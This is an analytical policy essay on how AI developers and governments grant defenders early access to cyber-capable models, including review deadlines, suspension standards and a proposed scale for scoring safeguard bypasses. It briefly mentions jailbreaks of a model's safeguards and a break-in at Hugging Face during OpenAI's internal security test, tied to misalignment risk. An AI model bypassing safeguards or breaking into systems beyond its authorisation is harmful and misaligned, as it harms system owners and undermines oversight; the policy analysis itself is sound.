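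IAPS would select defenders by how much others depend on them and by how well they can use the model securely. These criteria can conflict, as when a rural hospital is essential to its patients but has no security engineer.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, take up this problem. They argue that access alone gives little to hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which run old systems and compete with banks for scarce security staff. Such organisations also can't let a new tool change their systems until somebody has checked that it won't interrupt essential services. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help in three ways:

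- decide which organisations need help first
- pay for tools that work in a real hospital or waterworks
- send engineers to install them

A programme at ARPA-H, an American government health research agency, already does some of this. The agency is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test the tools.

A quicker way to reach small organisations is through the security firms they already employ. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as Accenture, IBM and Sophos using its models on behalf of customers, who never get direct access. Anthropic lets an approved firm do similar work if its staff review everything the customer receives. Approving one firm could then help hundreds of hospitals, but an attacker who took over the firm's account might learn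 about flaws in all of their systems.

Open-source projects maintained by volunteers are short of people to work on patches. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits in August, partly for patching. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a person still has to review and release it. Maintainers already have thousands of unpatched reports, so more of the support should go towards paying people to do that work.

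### How these programmes go wrong

**Established firms get in first.** A new testing firm may have to wait a year for Anthropic's Red Team Access, even if its staff are skilled. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced institutions. One expert they interviewed wanted a person, rather than automatic checks, to assess applicants' information. A developer can look for bias against small firms by comparing approval rates for large and small applicants. If small firms are rejected more often but misuse the model no more than large ones once admitted, the requirements are probably too strict for them. New firms could complete a supervised trial period in place of a track record.

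**Foreign allies wait longer.** Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing group was mostly large American firms. The June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. But American organisations got Mythos 5 back first after the June suspension, and in September Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to some of them. The current terms list no nationality requirement, although the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. The delay can hurt Americans too, because an attacker may reach an American company through a foreign supplier. Publishing waiting times by country would show whether the gap has closed.

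**Members keep findings secret.** Anthropic at first required Glasswing members to keep their discoveries confidential. Its spokesperson said the members had requested this. Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says the revised terms let members inform other companies, governments, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices. The clearest sign of harmful secrecy would be an attack on an outsider through a flaw that a member already knew about.

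**Criminals steal or rent accounts.** Hardware keys make theft harder. For its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also generally accepts automated requests only from approved internet addresses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. These measures do less against a verified person who rents out an account, because that person can hand over the key too. To catch this, the developer has to notice a change in behaviour, such as an independent researcher's account suddenly being used day and night on hospital systems in three countries.

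**Insiders misuse their access.** Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved users, and 1 person in 5,000 would misuse the model. Three of the 15,000 users would then misuse it, even if every organisation were honest. Anthropic limits user numbers at its higher access levels, which helps, but Defense Access has no default limit. On Team plans, approval also covers every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

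Honest members can cause harm too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own security test, so checking users more thoroughly would not have prevented it, but strict limits on the model's network connections might have.

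**Waiting for admission shortens the head start.** In the earlier example, the faster bank had 282 of its 1,000 flaws left after a 12-week head start. If admission takes four of those weeks, 430 are left. Anthropic began accepting applications for direct use of a Mythos model 26 weeks after it announced Glasswing, about as long as open-weight models took to catch up with the best closed ones in Epoch AI's cyber tests. Some outsiders had partial access sooner, because Anthropic's scanning product began using Mythos 5 in August. But for many defenders, applications opened too late to give them much of a head start.

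### Who picks the winners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access makes AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A security firm with access to GPT-6 Cyber may win customers from a rival without it, even if the rival has better staff.

The companies also have a conflict of interest, since both sell their own security products. In August, Anthropic's scanning product could use Mythos 5 while outside firms in its verification programme still had only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Government involvement doesn't remove the problem, because officials may favour domestic companies or those with political influence.

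The best reply is that somebody has to choose who gets the model first as long as general release is too dangerous. If the developer refuses, either attackers get the model at the same time as defenders or no defenders get it. Giving it first to Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also protects the many people who use their software, including competitors of those two organizations.

That is a good argument for a head start of a few months, but a weaker one for a permanent programme, in which early members could turn privileged access into a lasting commercial advantage. Published criteria, written reasons for refusal and an appeal to somebody outside the company would reduce that risk. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind.

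### How to tell whether a programme works

**Time to admission** should be measured from application to the member's first use of the model. Approval can come earlier than first use, because an administrator often still has to turn on access. Members who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. The developer should publish the median time and the time by which 90 percent of applicants have access. Both figures should account for applicants who are still waiting, because otherwise a programme that has decided only the easy cases will look fast.

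**The share of critical organisations covered** is more informative than the number of members. If ten of a country's 2,000 water utilities have direct access, coverage is 0.5 percent. If approved security firms use the model to protect another 600, coverage rises to 30.5 percent. The developer should report the two groups separately and count only utilities that actually receive the service.

**Flaws repaired per admitted user** should exclude repairs that would have happened anyway. If a team of 20 repaired 40 serious flaws a month before it was admitted and 100 a month afterwards, the apparent gain is three a month per user. Comparing the team with similar teams still waiting for access would be more reliable than this before-and-after comparison. Large software companies will usually score best because they have the most code, so a developer that ranked all its members this way might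 wrongly conclude that hospitals were making poor use of their access.

**Misuse found** is the hardest measure to interpret, because a low number may mean that members behave well or that monitoring is poor. The developer can hire testers to submit false applications. If none of 50 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, so this test needs repeating. Testers can also take over an approved account with its owner's consent, use it for something forbidden, and measure how long the developer takes to shut it down.

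## How to write review rules that limit delay

A government that reviews AI models before release needs a written rule, whereas a company can change the terms of its own access programme at any time. The rule's deadlines, exemptions and defaults can affect defenders as much as the reviewers' judgement does.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Four of its provisions matter most for delay:

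- Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help to choose those partners.
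- The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and decides which patches are most urgent.
- The Department of Homeland Security helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise any requirement for a licence or permission to release a model. An earlier version reportedly set a 90-day period, which officials shortened after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

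The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so they also delay the defenders the order is meant to help. A full month of review uses up about a sixth of the defenders' head start if open-weight developers are six months behind, and a quarter if they are four months behind. Officials could avoid much of this loss by letting a few defenders use the model during the tests.

The order's tests also leave out biology, so a model that could help somebody design a virus would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

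Voluntary review can still put pressure on companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other companies' models. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial machinery for review. Chatham House reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. A company that feels unable to refuse such a request bears the burden of a compulsory rule without the protections a law could provide, such as a right of appeal.

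### The framework that stayed private

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

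Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review them.

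The voluntary American framework appears to leave out open-weight models. That is a strange gap, because review before release is more valuable when the release can't be undone. But the framework probably would not have reached the Chinese developers who worry US officials most, even if it had covered open-weight models. Some American open-weight developers may welcome the lighter treatment, while others fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

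Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's 1 September lawsuit to obtain the framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

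The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the way to challenge a decision or the criteria for trusted partners. A hospital can't prepare an application if it doesn't know what the government is looking for.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation acknowledges that the extra assessor would take time. Requiring the assessor to work within the existing 30 days would prevent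 further delay.

### Seven clauses a drafter has to choose

Drug law offers a precedent for most of the clauses an AI review rule needs.

| Clause | Drug precedent | Possible form for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline and default | Human trials can start after 30 days unless the FDA stops them | A developer can release a hosted model after 30 days unless the reviewer objects |
| Faster route | Priority review | Verified defenders use the model during the review |
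| Release on condition of later evidence | Accelerated approval | Permission expires unless the developer reports how the safeguards performed |
| Emergency permission | Authorisation of the first Covid vaccines | Vaccine teams or incident responders get fuller access in a crisis |
| Exemption for research and defence | Laboratory research needs no FDA approval | Contained safety tests and authorised security tests need no release permission |
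| Power to block or recall | Immediate suspension of a drug that is an "imminent hazard" | Suspension under a published standard, with reasons and an appeal |
| Report on the harm of delay | None | The reviewer estimates the harm on both sides |

A deadline has little force unless the rule specifies what happens if the agency misses it. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't act in time. Since then, it has needed the agency's approval. Human trials still follow the older approach. A company can start one 30 days after sending the FDA its plan, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". If it does, it has up to 30 days to explain the hold in writing.

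Suppose reviewers finish nine out of ten AI reviews in 30 days, but the tenth takes 180. The average delay is 45 days if developers must wait for an answer, but 30 if they can release after 30 days without one. However, the tenth model may have taken longest because it worried the reviewers most. A rule with a 30-day deadline could therefore let reviewers extend it once, by another 30 days, if they publish their reasons. That would also relieve some of the pressure that seems to have led to poor drug approvals just before deadlines.

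Release should be the default only if the developer can withdraw the model. For an open-weight model that meets the danger threshold, the developer should have to wait for a decision but be able to ask a court to order the agency to decide. An agency can also avoid a deadline by repeatedly calling an application incomplete, so it should have only a few days to ask for missing documents.

Companies have a strong incentive to get their products into any faster queue. Under American law, a company that develops certain drugs for neglected or rare childhood diseases can receive a voucher for priority review of another drug. The company can sell the voucher, and AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015. The vouchers reward useful research, but they also let companies buy faster review for drugs that may not be urgent. If an AI rule gave faster review to any "defensive" model, nearly every developer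 of a dual-use model would claim that label. It is safer to give verified users the faster route than to give it to models labeled as protective.

A regulator can allow release on condition that the developer provides evidence later. Drugs approved this way show that a company may delay providing the evidence once its product is on sale. To discourage this, the regulator could give an AI developer permission for only six months, require it to collect data on missed harms and false blocks from the first day, and withdraw permission if it does not report them. Users should get at least a month's warning before permission expires, because a hospital may by then depend on the model.

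**Emergency permission.** An emergency clause needs an early expiry date as well as a low standard of proof. In March 2020, for example, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some Covid patients on weak evidence. It revoked the authorisation in June, after better evidence suggested that the drug didn't work. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable clause for high-risk systems. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, a national authority can allow a system onto the market for a limited time before the usual checks are complete. For dual-use models, developers could vet vaccine teams and incident responders before a crisis and give them fuller access for 30 days when one begins.

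**Exemption for research and defence.** Exempting everything a developer does before release would leave out some of the riskiest uses. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a company's staff may have privileged access to its strongest system and use it for valuable work such as automating AI research. OpenAI's internal security tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face when some of the models involved were not yet public.

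The August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. That might reduce the risk of an accident or theft, but it could also keep safety researchers from fixing the faults that officials find. A better rule would exempt contained testing and safety work but require the developer to report other high-risk internal uses.

The FDA reports each year on how often it met its review deadlines, but it doesn't have to estimate how many patients were harmed by waiting. A reviewer of AI models could publish, with each decision to delay a model, estimates of the harm the delay would cause and the harm it would prevent. In the worksheet example for cyber defence, the reviewer would report that a four-week delay would lead to about eight break-ins and prevent about four.

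Because an agency can choose assumptions that justify a delay, it should give its estimate as a range, state which other models defenders and attackers could use, and, six months later, compare the estimate with what happened. It can publish these totals without revealing the test questions or the flaws.

### A standard for suspending a model

In June the government had a way to suspend Anthropic's models but had published no standard for using it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its export rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, but it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

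The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the reported bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only minor, known flaws. Without a published standard, it was unclear how serious a bypass had to be to justify a suspension. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should trigger action.

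Drug law normally gives a company a chance at a hearing before the FDA withdraws a drug's approval. If the drug is an "imminent hazard", the health secretary can suspend the approval first and offer a quick hearing afterwards. Joseph Califano, then health secretary, used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The standard is so demanding that the power has hardly been used since, which shows that a recall clause can also fail by being too hard to use.

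After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring safeguard bypasses, or jailbreaks, on four criteria. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
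| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes specialist knowledge | The method is widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how soon the bypass could lead to an attack. Anthropic intends the scale mainly to help developers decide how urgently to respond. The proposal gives no numerical scores and no threshold for a recall.

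Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A well-known one-line trick unlocks many tasks, but any free model can already do them. It scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. A little-known method that unlocks a dangerous new ability might score 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8. A recall threshold of 9 would trigger a recall for the harmless trick but not for the dangerous method.

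A recall standard should therefore start with capability gain. If the gain is low, the government has little reason to suspend the model, however easy the bypass is. If the gain is high, the other scores can help determine how quickly to act. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass scores close to zero for capability gain, because every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report.

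The scale also leaves out the harm a suspension does to defenders, so an official would need to estimate that separately. Because developers have an interest in low scores, and a government that has already ordered a suspension in high ones, an independent tester should do the scoring and repeat it if a secret method becomes public.

### Laws that may discourage security research

A rule can delay defenders even if it never mentions them. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They create no liability for researchers, but they also lack a *safe harbour*, a clause that would protect authorised security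 research done with an AI model.

Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests that merely look like attacks. The wording of the bills affects how large that risk is:

- Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". It doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester whose client has agreed to the test.
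- California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A person directing a test is outside this wording, but an automated scanner doing an authorised test might not be.
- Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has granted, so an authorised test is not an attack at all.

Disclose.io argues that these laws can restrict ordinary security testing even though they concern disasters. The California group of bills sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary security test would approach. But Disclose.io points out that a developer can't wait to see how much damage a request will do, so it has to restrict capabilities that could lead to a disaster, and a tester may need the same ones.

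This is a reasonable prediction, but Disclose.io presents it as an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills appeared. The effect would be hard to measure by comparing states, because developers generally use the same filters across the country. Researchers could instead send the same set of authorised requests to each model before and after a law takes effect, while accounting for other changes to the filters.

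Connecticut's definition is a good start. A safe harbour could add that a developer does not breach its safety duties merely by helping with a security test, if it has verified the tester and kept a record of the authorisation. The safe harbour should not protect a developer that ignores signs that the authorisation is false.

The European Union's AI Act has wider exemptions, but they don't cover most civilian defenders. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models made solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A hospital's use of a general-purpose model to find software flaws doesn't make the model exempt.

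Under the Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without asking for permission. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that refuse. Approval queues are therefore unlikely to delay a model, but a developer worried about fines might release it later in Europe or make its filters stricter. European lawmakers could reduce that incentive by making clear that helping verified defenders is compatible with the duty to reduce risk.

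### Who should be able to say no

OpenAI and Anthropic both want defenders to have strong models, but they disagree about whether an outside body should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's April plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, begins with "democratizing cyber defense". The company argues that because attackers can do real harm with ordinary models, the best ones should not be limited to a small group of partners. It would rather equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

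In June OpenAI proposed a system of outside evaluation in which the evaluator cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with the proposal Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse releases that fail safety tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, an evaluator that wrongly judged a model unsafe could not keep it from defenders, but an evaluator that was right about the danger could not keep the model from attackers.

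Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and argues that governments need binding rules because AI is advancing much faster than legislation (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and an independent evaluator would review the results.

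The framework offers several ways to stop an agency from abusing the power to block:

- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as missing reports or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.
- It might have to ask a court to impose the remedy. In an urgent case, a temporary remedy could lapse unless the court upheld it.
- It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and a developer could get a quick review by a court.

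These are strong protections, but the list of violations covers only the danger a model poses, not the harm it could prevent. An agency could follow every step and still cause more deaths by blocking a model than by allowing it. The list may also be too narrow in an emergency, because the agency could not act on its own evidence if an evaluator missed a serious danger.

Others object to who makes the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that Congress and the public can question its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the current arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A civilian agency would address much of Trahan's complaint, but addressing Thierer's would require clear limits on the agency's power.

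Gilad Abiri's 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that countries need not give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri says that a technical lead lasts only months, too short a time to justify giving up lasting protection, and that clear rules can encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty. The June suspension supports this second point, since a hospital can plan around a 30-day review more easily than around a sudden shutdown. But the fall in new drugs after 1962 suggests that even a well-meant rule can hold back useful products. Whether safety rules conflict with innovation depends on how long the review takes and what it catches.

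The best compromise is probably to let officials block an application with an order that expires quickly. In the worksheet example, a wrongful suspension leads to about two break-ins a week, so a wrongful three-day order would lead to about one break-in and a six-month order to more than 50. A short order still gives officials time to test whether the danger is real.

### A model provision, tested on the June suspension

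The following provision would apply to a model that its developer has already released and can still withdraw.

> A government agency may suspend an AI model only under these conditions:
>
> 1. The agency has credible evidence that the model gives attackers a seriously dangerous ability that they cannot get from other available models.
> 2. The agency gives the developer this evidence on the day of the order, under secrecy rules if necessary, and states what change would end the suspension.
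> 3. The order covers only the versions, functions and users that create the danger. Verified defenders keep their access unless the agency has evidence that they are part of the danger.
> 4. The order ends after 72 hours unless a judge finds that independent tests support it and that it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. The judge may extend it for up to 14 days at a time, and the developer may appeal.
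> 5. Within seven days of the order, the agency publishes its reasons and its estimates of the harm the suspension would prevent and the harm it would cause, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
> 6. No agency may use another law to suspend the model for the same danger.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, might well have counted as credible evidence, so the government could still have suspended Fable 5 that evening. The government would have had to give Anthropic the report immediately. Mythos 5 would have stayed available to its defensive users, including those abroad, because the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

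Independent testers would then have had the weekend to try the same tasks on weaker models. If they had found what Anthropic later found, the order would have ended by Monday evening. Fable 5 would have been unavailable for three days instead of almost 19, and defenders would not have lost Mythos 5 at all. Keeping Mythos 5 available would have avoided about one break-in over two weeks, according to the earlier estimate for the June suspension, which assumes 5,000 unrepaired flaws instead of the worksheet's 20,000. Hospitals would also have seen that a mistaken suspension would not last long.

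The provision also has to work when the government is right. Suppose somebody found an easy way past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and could use all of its hacking ability. In the British tests, that model compromised the hardest network every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Testers could establish this difference within 72 hours, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours. A judge would then have good reason to keep the public version offline while OpenAI repaired the safeguards. Verified defenders would continue to use the model during the repairs.

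The 72-hour limit would be dangerous if the government had no testers ready, because a harmful model could return to use before anyone had checked it. Congress would need to pay for a team that can start work at any hour, and for judges with the clearance to read its results. Congress would also have to accept the ban on using other laws for the same purpose, because otherwise the Commerce Department could bypass the whole provision by sending another export-control letter.
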